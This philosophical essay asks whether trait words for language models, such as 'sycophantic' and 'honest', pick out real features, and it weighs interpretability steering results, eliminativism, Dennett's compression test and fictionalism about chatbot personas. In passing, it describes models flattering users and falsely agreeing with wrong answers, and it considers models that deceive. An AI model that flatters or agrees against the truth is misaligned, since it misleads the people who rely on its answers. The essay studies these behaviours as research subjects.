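# Trait words for language models and the case for replacing them with internal features

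## Trait words, internal features and the argument for dropping the words

People describe language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, with words they otherwise use for human character, such as "honest", "sycophantic" and "power-seeking". These trait words ascribe a lasting disposition, so someone who calls a model sycophantic expects it to flatter and give in again tomorrow, and on other subjects. Researchers can now read and alter the numbers inside a model while it runs, and what they find often doesn't match these words. That raises a question philosophers have long asked about people: do everyday words for what goes on in a mind name anything real, or will a better vocabulary replace them?

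If a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks a model for its view, the model may call the user brilliant, agree that the answer is 5, or do both. Most people would call any of these replies sycophantic. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that flattery and false agreement correspond to separate directions inside the models they studied, and that they could increase either one with little effect on the other. Many other papers treat the two as a single trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, defines a sycophantic model as one that puts user satisfaction first "by emphasizing praise and agreement". If flattery and false agreement are separate inside models, it is not obvious what should happen to the word "sycophancy".

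### Looking inside a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word or part of a word. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the model converts each token into a long list of numbers, then revises the list through a series of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate lists are the model's activations, and they last only as long as the computation. The model's weights are more permanent numbers, set during training, that determine how each layer revises the lists.

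A feature is a finer variable within the activations, usually a direction, that researchers can measure and change. A list of a few thousand numbers marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a fixed set of proportions for shifting all the numbers at once. On the usual account, features do not correspond one to one with neurons, the individual units of the network. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Combinations like these let a network represent many more concepts than it has neurons.

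The cheapest way to find a direction is subtraction. Researchers collect responses that flatter and responses that do not, record the activations for both, and average each set:

w = (average activation with the behavior) − (average activation without it)

The result, w, is a difference-of-means direction. Where the two sets differ in a trait, it is a trait direction.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Probes could still tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering. They add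 a multiple of the direction w to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αw, and observe the behavior. A positive α should strengthen the behavior and a negative α should weaken it. If a single mechanism produced both flattery and false agreement, steering one should also change the other. The sycophancy experiment is based on this reasoning.

All of these methods start from a property chosen in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features first and people work out afterwards what they represent. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, drawn from a large list it builds up during training. Researchers adopted SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural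 Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls that neuron and argues that SAEs were mostly unnecessary and that neurons can be interpreted directly. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that larger models need more neurons for each token, even if those neurons are a smaller share of the total. Researchers therefore have no agreed list of internal parts to compare with the trait words yet.

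### The eliminativist argument

Eliminativism about some kind of thing is the claim that there are no such things. Everyone is an eliminativist about witches. Applied to trait words for language models, the argument goes like this:

1. Trait words belong to a rough theory of behavior, which people use to explain and predict what models do.
2. A finer theory, in terms of features, describes the same system.
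3. The categories of the finer theory cut across the trait words.
4. So the trait words refer to nothing in the model.

This argument was first made about human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces it to a group of mid-century philosophers. Wilfrid Sellars proposed in 1956 that people's conception of their own minds may come from a theoretical framework they inherit from their culture, and Paul Feyerabend later suggested that this framework might be radically false. The best-known version is Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), which criticizes "folk psychology", the common-sense practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and fears. Churchland treats folk psychology as an empirical theory with its own laws (for example, whoever fears that something is so desires that it not be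 so), so the theory could turn out to be false.

Churchland argues that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or learning, and that it has barely improved since Sophocles. He adds that chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience fit together into one account of human behavior, while the categories of folk psychology look "orthogonal to" theirs. Premise 3 derives from this last complaint. Despite his reputation for a stronger view, Churchland concludes only that a theory in this condition is a serious candidate for elimination.

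Not all of this carries over to trait words. Churchland's targets were beliefs and desires, which come with a detailed web of laws. A trait word implies only that certain behaviors go together and persist, so there is less in it that could be false. His history of folk psychology is more awkward for defenders of trait words. People once ascribed anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon, and over two or three thousand years they narrowed such ascriptions to the higher animals. Calling software honest or power-seeking widens them again, and a follower of Churchland could fairly call that a relapse. The natural reply is that nobody ever predicted the moon's behavior from its jealousy, whereas people do seem to have some success predicting chatbots from their traits. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends a modest version of this reply. It argues that ordinary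 practice gives a defeasible reason to ascribe to language models states that require little metaphysically, such as beliefs and desires, but much less reason to ascribe consciousness. Behavioral dispositions presumably require little too.

Many critics of Churchland have attacked premise 1 on the ground that common sense is not a theory. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, add that the phrase "folk psychology" is ambiguous. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, an eliminativist needs to claim only that a concept sets some requirements and that nothing comes close to meeting them. For example, cherubs don't exist, even though they aren't part of any theory.

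Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) applied the argument to neural networks in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then there are no beliefs. On the common-sense view, they say, beliefs and desires are separate states, each with its own meaning and each able to cause behavior while the others play no part. Suppose Alice wanted to send some e-mail and also wanted to talk to her research assistant, and went to the office. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which desire made her go.

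To show what a system without such states looks like, they trained a tiny network, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to sort sixteen sentences such as "Dogs have fur" into true and false. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In an ordinary database one could point to the added entry, but the differences between these two networks were spread throughout them, and no part of either network represented any one sentence. The countless possible networks that store the fact that dogs have fur also share nothing projectible that network theory can describe, meaning no pattern one could expect to find in the next such network. Common sense puts everyone who believes that dogs have fur into one psychological kind, but on this account network theory has no such kind.

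Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden but discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, and they left it to their critics to show that one was likely. Interpretability research has since provided some evidence of such an encoding in language models. Vennemeyer and colleagues report directions that they can steer separately, and they find much the same arrangement in several families of models. The small networks lacked this kind of projectible structure. The experiment also has a counterpart to Alice's two desires. A model may agree with a user because the claim is true or because the user made it, and the two cases can be distinguished by the activations in the middle layers even when the words of the reply are identical.

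The eliminativist about trait words therefore has a different complaint from Ramsey and colleagues, who found no discrete parts at all. In the case of "sycophantic", there are discrete parts, but they do not match the word.

One reply that Ramsey and colleagues gave their critics still needs an answer. They refused to identify a belief with a pattern of activation because beliefs outlast activations. People who know that kangaroos are marsupials go on knowing it for years without thinking about it. The same is true of traits. Researchers find a trait direction in passing activity, so the lasting trait can only be the model's disposition, fixed in its weights, to produce activity along that direction. Ramsey and colleagues rejected this move for beliefs because the dispositions in their networks could not be separated from one another. Steering results suggest that the dispositions behind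 some traits are easier to separate, but this has to be tested for each trait.

### Demons and weeds

Even if premises 1 to 3 are all true of some trait word, it does not follow that the word refers to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes concluding that a thing does not exist from revising the theory of it, two outcomes that early eliminativists tended to conflate. People concluded that there are no demons because nothing in the modern understanding of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles an evil spirit. Physicists, by contrast, revised almost everything about the old conception of light but still held that light exists, identifying it with a form of electromagnetic radiation. Ramsey and colleagues similarly point out that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but it would be absurd to say that Copernicus showed they do not exist.

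When categories cut across one another, the result is typically different again. The encyclopedia's example is weeds, which certainly exist, but botany has no use for the category because it depends on what gardeners want and includes plants of many unrelated kinds. Paul Griffiths made a similar case against "emotion", which covers automatic responses such as fear, more reflective states such as jealousy, and states that are largely social constructions. He thought that quite different mechanisms lie behind them and that psychology should use separate categories. Separating them would not make fear or jealousy any less real. In 2021, William Ramsey proposed calling this "kind dissolution" to distinguish it from eliminativism proper. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, also resists concluding too quickly that such things don't exist, using tables and chairs as the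 example.

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also needs the premise that nothing in the model comes close to what the word describes. Ramsey and colleagues admit that philosophy of science has no general answer to how close is close enough, and that the decision is "bound to be a judgment call". Stich later came to think that this defeats eliminativism, because the thesis has no clear content without a principled test for when a term fails to refer. That seems too strong, since people gave up demons without a theory of reference. But without a general test, anyone who proposes to abolish a trait word should say beforehand what would count as finding its referent.

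A trait word can be kept if it names one thing in the model, split if it names several things that need separate words, or dropped if it names nothing. Only the last verdict is strict eliminativism, and it is the hardest to establish.

For "sycophantic", the internal evidence so far favors splitting the word into flattery and false agreement. Both exist, and people meant both when they used the word. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes the same distinction in behavior between praising and agreeing, and a model can do either without the other. On the other side, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which builds a questionnaire from people's ratings of chatbot conversations, finds three distinct factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that share an overall construct. The results could both be right, because that study measures how replies strike human readers and the steering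 experiment measures what happens in the activations. The word might refer to one thing in conversation but several inside the model.

The vocabulary has also changed little. Churchland expected a completed neuroscience to replace the old categories with ones unknown to common sense. But "flattery" and "agreement" are everyday words, and Vennemeyer and colleagues chose them before looking inside the model. The method partly requires this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note that SAEs, probes and steering vectors all need either a learned dictionary or labeled examples, and where people supply the labels, the directions reflect the boundaries of their words from the start. A finding that one everyday word covers two others challenges common sense less than premise 2 implies.

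### The coarse-graining defense

The obvious defense of a trait word is that it works at a higher level than features do, but this cannot by itself show that the word is worth keeping. The same defense would have protected alchemy, phlogiston and the four humors. Churchland made this kind of argument against functionalists, who held that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of, so no theory of the brain could displace them. He imagines an alchemist defending alchemy the same way against the new chemistry of Lavoisier and Dalton. The alchemist says that being "ensouled by mercury" was always a functional state, the disposition to reflect light, to liquefy under heat and so on. On this view, alchemy describes matter at its own level, and atoms are irrelevant.

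The coarse-graining defense tries to justify keeping trait words, whereas the alchemist merely asserts that his own terms should stay. To coarse-grain is to replace many detailed variables with fewer that ignore some of the differences between them, as temperature does with the motions of molecules. On this view, a trait word is worth keeping if ignoring the differences between its parts provides something the parts do not. The idea draws on Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern, a regularity that allows a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes this view of grammar in both brains and language models, treating linguistic theory as a high-level account of a messy underlying reality. The paper also warns that an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that is not there, so fine-grained structure is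 not guaranteed to be real either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, whose main aim used to be decomposing models into their components, now also studies model cognition at different levels of abstraction. The defense suggests three tests for a trait word: compression, prediction and intervention. The word should give a shorter description of a model's behavior than the model's features do, without losing too much. It should predict behavior in cases beyond those that suggested it. Changing the trait should also have one definite effect, however the change is made. Some success on these tests is not enough, because alchemists could also predict and control metals up to a point, and Churchland credits most of that success to the craft an apprentice learned from a master and very little to the four spirits.

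## Compression as the test of whether a trait is real

The compression test goes back to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett wanted a position between the view that beliefs are things in the head, as real as viruses, and the view that there are no beliefs. He thought both views were needlessly strong.

Dennett compares a belief to a center of gravity, a mathematical point that nobody would find by taking an object apart, but without which physics would be much clumsier. A precise definition isn't enough to make such a point useful. Dennett's "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is precisely defined but useless. Trait directions raise the same problem. Subtraction yields a direction for any two sets of text, so the mere existence of an "honesty direction" means little. Dennett uses compression to distinguish useful abstractions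 from useless ones.

### Dots and exceptions

Dennett's simplest example is a set of six frames, each made of 900 black or white dots and printed by the same program. The program printed every row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gives five black bars. Random noise changed some of the dots, more in some frames than in others. The bars are almost perfect in one frame and have vanished in the noisiest, frame F.

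Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a friend, exactly. The crudest way is to send a bit map, which gives the color of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. The sender could instead give a rule and its exceptions, such as "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others." If there are few exceptions, this message is much shorter than 900 bits. Each further exception lengthens it, and for frame F it is slightly longer than the bit map, because it states a rule and then so many exceptions that the rule saves nothing.

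Dennett counts a pattern as real if a description shorter than the bit map exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so patterns are objective. A noisy frame rewritten in hexadecimal digits would look like gibberish to any human reader, but it would be just as compressible.

A pattern can survive a surprising amount of noise. If a rule gets each dot wrong with probability p, the best possible code needs this many bits per dot to correct it:

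H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 for a perfect rule and 1 for a rule no better than a coin. One of Dennett's frames has 25% noise. If that means a quarter of the dots have the wrong color, H is about 0.81 and the frame costs about 730 bits, plus a few for the rule. So a rule that fails on one dot in four still saves nearly a fifth of the message. (The sender would need a cleverer code than a list of exceptions by number, since each number takes about ten bits and there would be 225 of them.)

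Sending just a letter for each of the six frames, A to F, would not count as compressing them. Dennett argues that a system of names has to cover every frame that might come up, and there are so many possible frames that the names would be as long as the bit maps. The same applies to trait words. Someone could coin a short word for "behaves exactly as this model has behaved in every test so far", but its definition would have to contain the whole record.

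### Two people betting on the same data

Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule that often fails, and chooses odds that allow for the failures. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated rule that fails only 5% of the time. Brown thinks Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that Brown works very hard for each prediction, whereas Jones can place more bets and is getting just as rich, which would not happen if the pattern were an illusion.

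Dennett sides with neither, because how much error to accept in return for simplicity depends on how dangerous the errors are and how much work one can do. Scientists often make this trade, as when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's or speak of single genes "for" inherited traits. Churchland expects neuroscience to displace folk psychology. Dennett replies on the same grounds that a finer theory is bound to predict more of what folk psychology treats as noise, but may be too unwieldy for anyone to want.

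Jones's profits matter because a pattern's popularity doesn't show that it is real. Dennett remarks that plenty of people have made money selling the patterns of astrology, but nobody has made money betting on them. Trait words for language models are certainly popular, but the test is whether someone who uses them wins bets about what a model will do next.

In Dennett's more troubling case of Ella, Jones and Brown interpret her beliefs and desires in ways that agree in outline but not in every prediction. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Brown was right about that but may have been wrong about other things, such as whether she would order steak or lobster, and over the years the two may be right equally often. Dennett concludes that there could be two equally real patterns in Ella's behavior, with no deeper fact that makes one the true account of her mind.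 The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, but Dennett thinks this understates the conflict, since the two scales never disagree about what will happen.

If Dennett is right, compression may not deliver a single correct list of traits, for people or for models. The example also shows that counting bits is limited because it weights every error equally. A description can compress Ella's behavior very well even if it gets her dinners right and her suicide wrong. Likewise, if a label is right about a model's honesty in a thousand trivial exchanges but wrong in the one that matters, the error adds only a few bits to the description.

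### Patterns with nothing matching inside

Dennett uses the Game of Life as a case between dots and people. The game, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbors, which determine its state at the next step. If exactly two neighbors are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is enough to predict every later state of the grid from its starting state.

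People who watch the grid soon stop talking about cells and start talking about "gliders", groups of five cells that creep diagonally across the plane, and "eaters", which can destroy a glider in four steps. Strictly, nothing on the grid moves, since cells only turn on and off, but predictions in terms of gliders are quick and usually right unless stray debris gets in the way. One can build a general-purpose computer out of such parts and program it to play chess, though it would take about 10 trillion cells and a screen three kilometers across. Someone who knew this could predict the next several hundred thousand steps of the grid by asking what a good chess player would do, which is far less work than predicting them from the bit map. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals.

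The grid does not contain beliefs about chess as a separate ingredient. Dennett's main disagreement with Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an inner language written in the brain, is about whether that matters. For Fodor, the pattern that folk psychology picks out is real only if a cleaner version of it exists inside the brain. In his view, behavior looks roughly orderly because an exactly orderly process produces it and noise then obscures the result. Dennett admits that he made his own six frames this way.

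So Dennett made more frames by nearly the opposite process. He scattered black dots in five blurry clouds with no edges. Then he repeatedly dropped a slit, three dots high, at random places and turned all the dots inside it to the majority color. Sharp-edged bars appeared, although he never drew one. Dennett and Churchland both suspect that beliefs look definite for a similar reason, which is that people report messy underlying states in discrete words.

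How much internal evidence can prove about a trait word depends on whether Fodor or Dennett is right. If Fodor is right, a researcher who searches a whole model and finds nothing that corresponds to "honest" has shown that the word refers to nothing. On Dennett's view, the word could still describe a real trait, provided that it compresses the model's behavior.

Dennett's frames show that an outer pattern can exist without a matching inner one, but not that this is common. They also give the other side some support, because the first process puts its edges at columns 10, 20 and 30, while the second sometimes puts them at 9, 11 or 19. A viewer who wants only a summary can ignore these differences, but they are evidence that the summary doesn't match the process. Similarly, a trait word with no single counterpart inside the model should work for typical cases and fail for borderline ones, as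 "sycophantic" does for a model that praises a user while telling her she is wrong.

### Counting bits for a trait word

Dennett's criterion refers to the shortest possible description, which no procedure can compute in general. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses a workable substitute from statistics, the total description length:

total bits = bits to state the model + bits to correct its errors

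"Model" here means any proposed summary of the data. Gładziejewski illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit per error. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16, so the second summary has the lowest total. Repeating "01101110" twice would reproduce the string exactly for 8 bits, but the method ranks only the descriptions someone has thought of, and this one was not among the candidates.

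The same calculation can test a trait word. Suppose that 40 language models each face 25 situations in which they could deceive someone, and a judge marks half of the 1,000 outcomes as honest and the rest as not honest. With no further information, a list of the outcomes takes 1,000 bits.

Labeling each model as high or low in honesty takes 40 bits. If the labels predict each outcome with 90% accuracy, correcting the errors takes H(0.1) = 0.469 bits per outcome, or 469 bits in all, for a total of 509. If a second label for each model corrected none of the errors, adding it would raise the total to 549 bits, so one label would be enough.

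Suppose instead that 15 of the situations follow one label and the other 10 follow a second, independent label. The first label doesn't help predict the 400 outcomes in those 10 situations, so each outcome takes a full bit. With one label, the total is 40 + 281 + 400, or about 721 bits, which is still shorter than the list, but adding the second label reduces it to 80 + 469 = 549 bits.

Finally, suppose that no label predicts anything. Then the labels cost 40 bits and save none.

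| What the outcomes follow | List | One label | Two labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, in all 25 situations | 1,000 | 509 | 549 | keep |
| One label in 15 situations, another in 10 | 1,000 | 721 | 549 | split |
| No label | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1,080 | drop |

These totals leave out some small items, such as the bits needed to state the error rate and to specify which situations go with which label. Specifying the situations takes at most 25 bits, and adding either item wouldn't change a verdict.

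A meaningless trait word would fail the compression test even if the labels were chosen after seeing the outcomes. If every outcome were a coin toss, giving each model whichever label better fit its 25 results would make the labels match about 58% of the outcomes. That would save only 19 bits, fewer than the 40 needed to record the labels. The labels would have to match about 62% of the outcomes to save as many bits as they use.

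But 62% is a low threshold. A word could meet it and still be wrong more than a third of the time, so passing the test shows that there is some pattern but doesn't show that anyone should rely on the word. How much a word compresses the data is more informative than whether it compresses the data at all.

The even split between honest and dishonest outcomes also matters. If 90% of the outcomes were honest, whichever model produced them, stating that once and correcting the exceptions would take 469 bits without any labels, so labels would have to improve on 469 bits rather than 1,000. Petersen points out in *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations* that a surplus of ones over zeros is enough to compress a long string, without explaining the surplus. A high average honesty score is a pattern of this kind. It describes the models as a group and gives no reason to call one of them honest and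 another not.

Real cases may well fall between keeping a word and splitting it. Take the 15 and 10 situations again, but suppose that the two labels agree for nine models out of ten. With one label, the full description now takes about 593 bits, because that label also predicts the situations that follow the other one fairly well. With two labels, it takes about 528, because the second label takes few bits to state once the first is known. Splitting still saves about 65 bits, down from 172. But the single word already saves about 400, and people might reasonably go on using it for everyday purposes, much as they say "bad weather" when a forecaster would want to know whether it is wind or rain.

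### Whether every pattern would pass

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that neither compression nor projectibility can separate real patterns from bogus ones. McAllister uses "pattern" more broadly than Dennett does, for anything that one can subtract from the data:

data = pattern + remainder

Any series of the right length fits this formula with some remainder, so every dataset contains every possible pattern at some level of noise. Scientists regularly find several useful patterns in the same measurements. Oceanographers, for example, see a bulge in the height of the sea surface that puts the equator about 20 kilometers above the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also see broad hills and valleys that come from uneven gravity and leave the sea around Iceland some 150 meters higher than around Sri Lanka. They attribute local differences, such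 as the 0.2 meters between the two ends of the Panama Canal, to factors such as tides, currents and winds.

McAllister objects to using projectibility to test whether a pattern is real. He argues that a pattern that seems to fail in new data is still present, but with more noise than before. Calling it unreal would require setting a maximum level of noise, and any such level is a convention.

The argument against compression as a test is that how well a pattern compresses results depends on the surrounding noise, which has nothing to do with whether the pattern is real. Suppose a real cause leaves a pattern in an experiment, and this pattern compresses the results better than a bogus one. If the other causes then change so that they swamp the real pattern and happen to favor the bogus one, the bogus pattern will compress the new results better, even though the real cause still works as before.

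McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. The world produced every part of the data, so any part is evidence of something. For example, astronomers treated the marks that atmospheric ozone leaves in the spectra of stars as a nuisance until R. Elizabeth Griffin used old spectra to find out how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

Petersen had already answered an earlier version of this argument. On his account, a pattern counts only if the rule and a record of its noise are together shorter than the data. This sets the limit on noise, without relying on convention, at the point where the rule no longer shortens the description. For the labels in the example, that point was an accuracy of about 62%. Most data cannot be shortened much, because there are too few short descriptions. In any given code, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits,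 so a saving of 491 bits is very unlikely to arise by chance.

McAllister's argument about swamping still holds, because causes other than the trait can affect whether a trait word compresses test results. If "honest" fails to compress the results of one set of tests, the models may still differ in honesty, because strongly worded instructions in the prompts may have hidden the difference. If it succeeds, the labels may reflect something else, such as the size of the models or the company that trained them. Both possibilities are reasons to vary the tests.

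McAllister's conclusion that all patterns are real would not help a defender of trait words. Being honest on Tuesdays would then be a real pattern too, and nobody could ever drop a word because it refers to nothing. People would still have to choose which patterns to name. McAllister accepts that scientists make this choice on practical grounds, and the bit counts are as useful for it as before. Andersen (2024) argues similarly in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that the bare definition of a pattern was never supposed to rule in or out the perverse examples that critics invent.

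### How much the judge contributes

Dennett observes that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones, and infers that they are compressed descriptions of the low-level behavior. Tyler Millhouse, who defends a version of Dennett's theory, argues in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) that the practice of data scientists complicates this inference, because a simple and successful model need not be a compressed description of what it models.

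The honesty example has this gap. The models produced 1,000 replies, each perhaps several hundred words long, and nobody could reconstruct a single sentence of them from the labels. A judge read every reply and decided whether it was honest, and the 1,000 bits record only those decisions. So the labels compress the judge's decisions, which are one step removed from the behavior.

Millhouse has also proposed a way to account for that step. As the Santa Fe Institute summarizes it, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The institute's example of a pattern that exists only in the interpretation comes from a brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers found a signal that seemed to correlate with taking another's perspective, and they published the result as a warning to their colleagues. According to Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real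 or imagined?*, Millhouse counts an interpretation as simple when the states it groups together resemble one another and differ from the rest.

For a trait word, the interpretation is the judge's rulebook. If different judges can sort the replies the same way using a sentence or two, the pattern is probably in the replies, but if they need forty pages of special cases, much of it is in the rulebook. A page of English holds well over 1,000 bits, which is more than the labels saved. The table can leave out the rulebook's length because the list and the labels rely on the same judge. A comparison between trait words and internal features would have to include it, because measuring the features requires no judge of honesty, though it does require plenty of other machinery.

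### The demand that a pattern be indispensable

James Ladyman and Don Ross offered a stricter definition in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), which McAllister quotes. They wanted to avoid two results that Dennett seemed willing to accept: a huge number of real patterns, and a reality that depends on how much noise the observer will put up with. On their definition a pattern is real if it meets these conditions:

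1. It is projectible.
2. It carries information about at least one pattern in the data, in an encoding with less "logical depth" than the bit map. Logical depth is roughly the amount of computation needed to unpack a description.
3. No physically possible device could project that same pattern by using another real pattern of lower logical depth.

The third condition, which is new, is that a pattern must predict something that no simpler real pattern could. In the first row of the table, a second honesty label would fail because the first already predicts everything the second would. In the second row, both labels pass because each predicts outcomes that the other cannot.

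McAllister objects first that "physically possible" relies on current physics, which is circular if the aim is to find out from scratch what the world contains. That may matter in metaphysics, but we can assume current physics when asking whether a chatbot is honest. McAllister's second objection is that the definition allows only one real pattern in each dataset, the most economical, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. This seems to misread them. Their condition excludes a pattern if a more economical one captures the same features of the data, but different patterns can capture different features. The bulge at the equator and the drop along the Panama Canal would both meet this condition.

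More recently, Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* gives a simpler version of the idea, that to be real is to be indispensable to generalizations that extend to new cases and that predict and explain what happens. He adds that the Game of Life is a misleading example, because gliders show up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells, while the objects of science usually show up in several. Scientists accepted atoms, for example, after quite different methods had given the same value for Avogadro's number, which fixes how many atoms there are in a given amount of a substance. By this standard, the case for a trait is weak if it appears only in a model's answers to one questionnaire, however well it compresses them. The trait should also appear in other data, such as the model's behavior when it has tools, and perhaps its activations.

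### Jade

A word can be useful, precise and familiar and still fail to project, meaning that observations of some of the things it names don't support conclusions about the rest. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the example of jade in 1992. Jewelers use the word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel much alike. Suppose someone tests many pieces of jade, finds that all are green, and concludes that all jade is green. If every piece happened to be jadeite, the sample provides no evidence about nephrite. Kim thought mental words would have the same problem if very different physical states could realize the same mental state. Pain in humans and pain in some quite different creature would then be like jadeite and nephrite, and science should study them separately.

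Fodor replied in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years* (1997) that Kim had picked an unrepresentative case. Jade is just jadeite or nephrite, so there is no reason to expect laws about jade as such. A state like pain is different if generalizations about it hold across the various things that realize it. Whether they hold is an empirical question, which the existence of several realizers does not settle. This is compatible with Fodor's demand for an inner pattern, because he required thoughts to have structures in the head, but not the same physical structure in every head.

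In the second row of the table, honesty is like jade. A model that is honest in some of the 15 situations will probably be honest in the rest, but this doesn't help predict whether it will be honest in the other 10. Calling the model "honest" after testing only the 15 would be the jeweler's mistake. The first row could be the kind of case Fodor had in mind. Honesty there might depend on one mechanism in some models and a different one in others, yet honesty in one situation would still predict honesty in the other situations.

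So a trait word can have several parts behind it without being like jade, as long as evidence about one part is evidence about the others. This was true in the in-between case, where the two labels agreed for nine models in ten. A tester who had seen only the 15 situations would still have predicted the other 10 with 82% accuracy.

### The fictionalist

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still deny that any model is honest, because a trait word can be useful for summarizing and predicting the behavior of a character who doesn't exist. The word "observant" sums up many scenes about Sherlock Holmes and helps a reader guess what he will do in the next story, but Holmes is fictional, and Conan Doyle need not have been observant himself.

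*Fictionalism about Personas* defends this view of chatbots. It grants that folk psychology is effective for predicting language models, and considers three explanations of why. Realists hold that the model really has the mental states of the persona, or character, it presents. Simulationists hold that the model simulates the persona, and fictionalists hold that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The paper argues that realism cannot explain how training would produce such mental states, and that simulationism, taken literally, raises difficult conceptual questions. It advises interpretability researchers to distinguish the properties of a model from those of its characters.

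An earlier fictionalist, Mallory (2023), proposed that people who talk to chatbots are playing a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who can make assertions. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that this overlooks how chatbots differ from pocket calculators. We can pretend that a calculator is asserting something, but the pretense serves no purpose, whereas Mallory himself seems to think that make-believe about chatbots yields knowledge of their inner workings. A fictionalist might answer that scientific models are fictions that yield knowledge too. But if everything in science is fiction in this sense, calling a trait fictional doesn't distinguish it from anything else in science. Millhouse also rejects the premise that all scientific models are useful fictions. In the University of Arizona College of Information Science's interview *Real Patterns in Science and Nature*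 (2026), he presents Dennett's theory as the alternative, because it explains how an idealized model can still inform us about reality.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) agree with the fictionalist that mental states belong to the character and not to the underlying model. But they hold that the character is real and exists in the conversation, and that its beliefs and desires are real patterns there.

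Keeling and Street begin with a case that seems to count against their view. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons. She plays a Ruthless Queen, and he plays a servile bard called Cadenza. Callum can predict what Roberta will say next from the Queen's wish to keep order at court, but could never do so from the state of Roberta's neurons. The Queen's desires therefore compress the game very well. Keeling and Street still deny that the Queen has a mind, because a better description is available. It includes only Roberta's and Callum's minds, with their beliefs about the characters and their wish to keep the game going. It predicts the game equally well and also covers the moments when somebody drops out of character to argue about the rules. A description therefore has to be better than its rivals as well as better than the bit map.

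Keeling and Street argue that chatbots have no equivalent of Roberta. Successive replies in a conversation may come from different copies of a model, or from different models. Keeling and Street also cite early evidence that, outside dialogues, trained chatbots produce output that makes little sense in psychological terms. But the character isn't only in the user's imagination, like Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking. But two users who make predictions about a chatbot can check them against its next reply, and would correct them in the same way.

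The compression test answers someone who thinks traits are mere projection, which the fictionalist does not. Readers of Conan Doyle can also check their guesses about Holmes against the next story. The fictionalist's case therefore depends on the claim that nothing behind the character has a psychology of its own, which is partly an empirical matter. If a model kept some disposition through every character it played, a description of the model would start to predict its behavior better than descriptions of the characters, just as it does for Roberta.

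Bit counts can help show whether honesty belongs to the model or to the character it plays. Suppose that each of the 40 models plays the same five characters, and each character faces five situations, which again makes 1,000 outcomes. If honesty depends only on the model, one label per model is enough and the total is 509 bits, as before. If it depends only on the character, five labels are enough and the total is 474 bits. If each pairing of model and character has its own independent label, the total with all 200 labels is 669 bits. In that last case, using only one label per model would save little. If that label described how the model behaves as one of the five characters, the total would still be about 934 bits.

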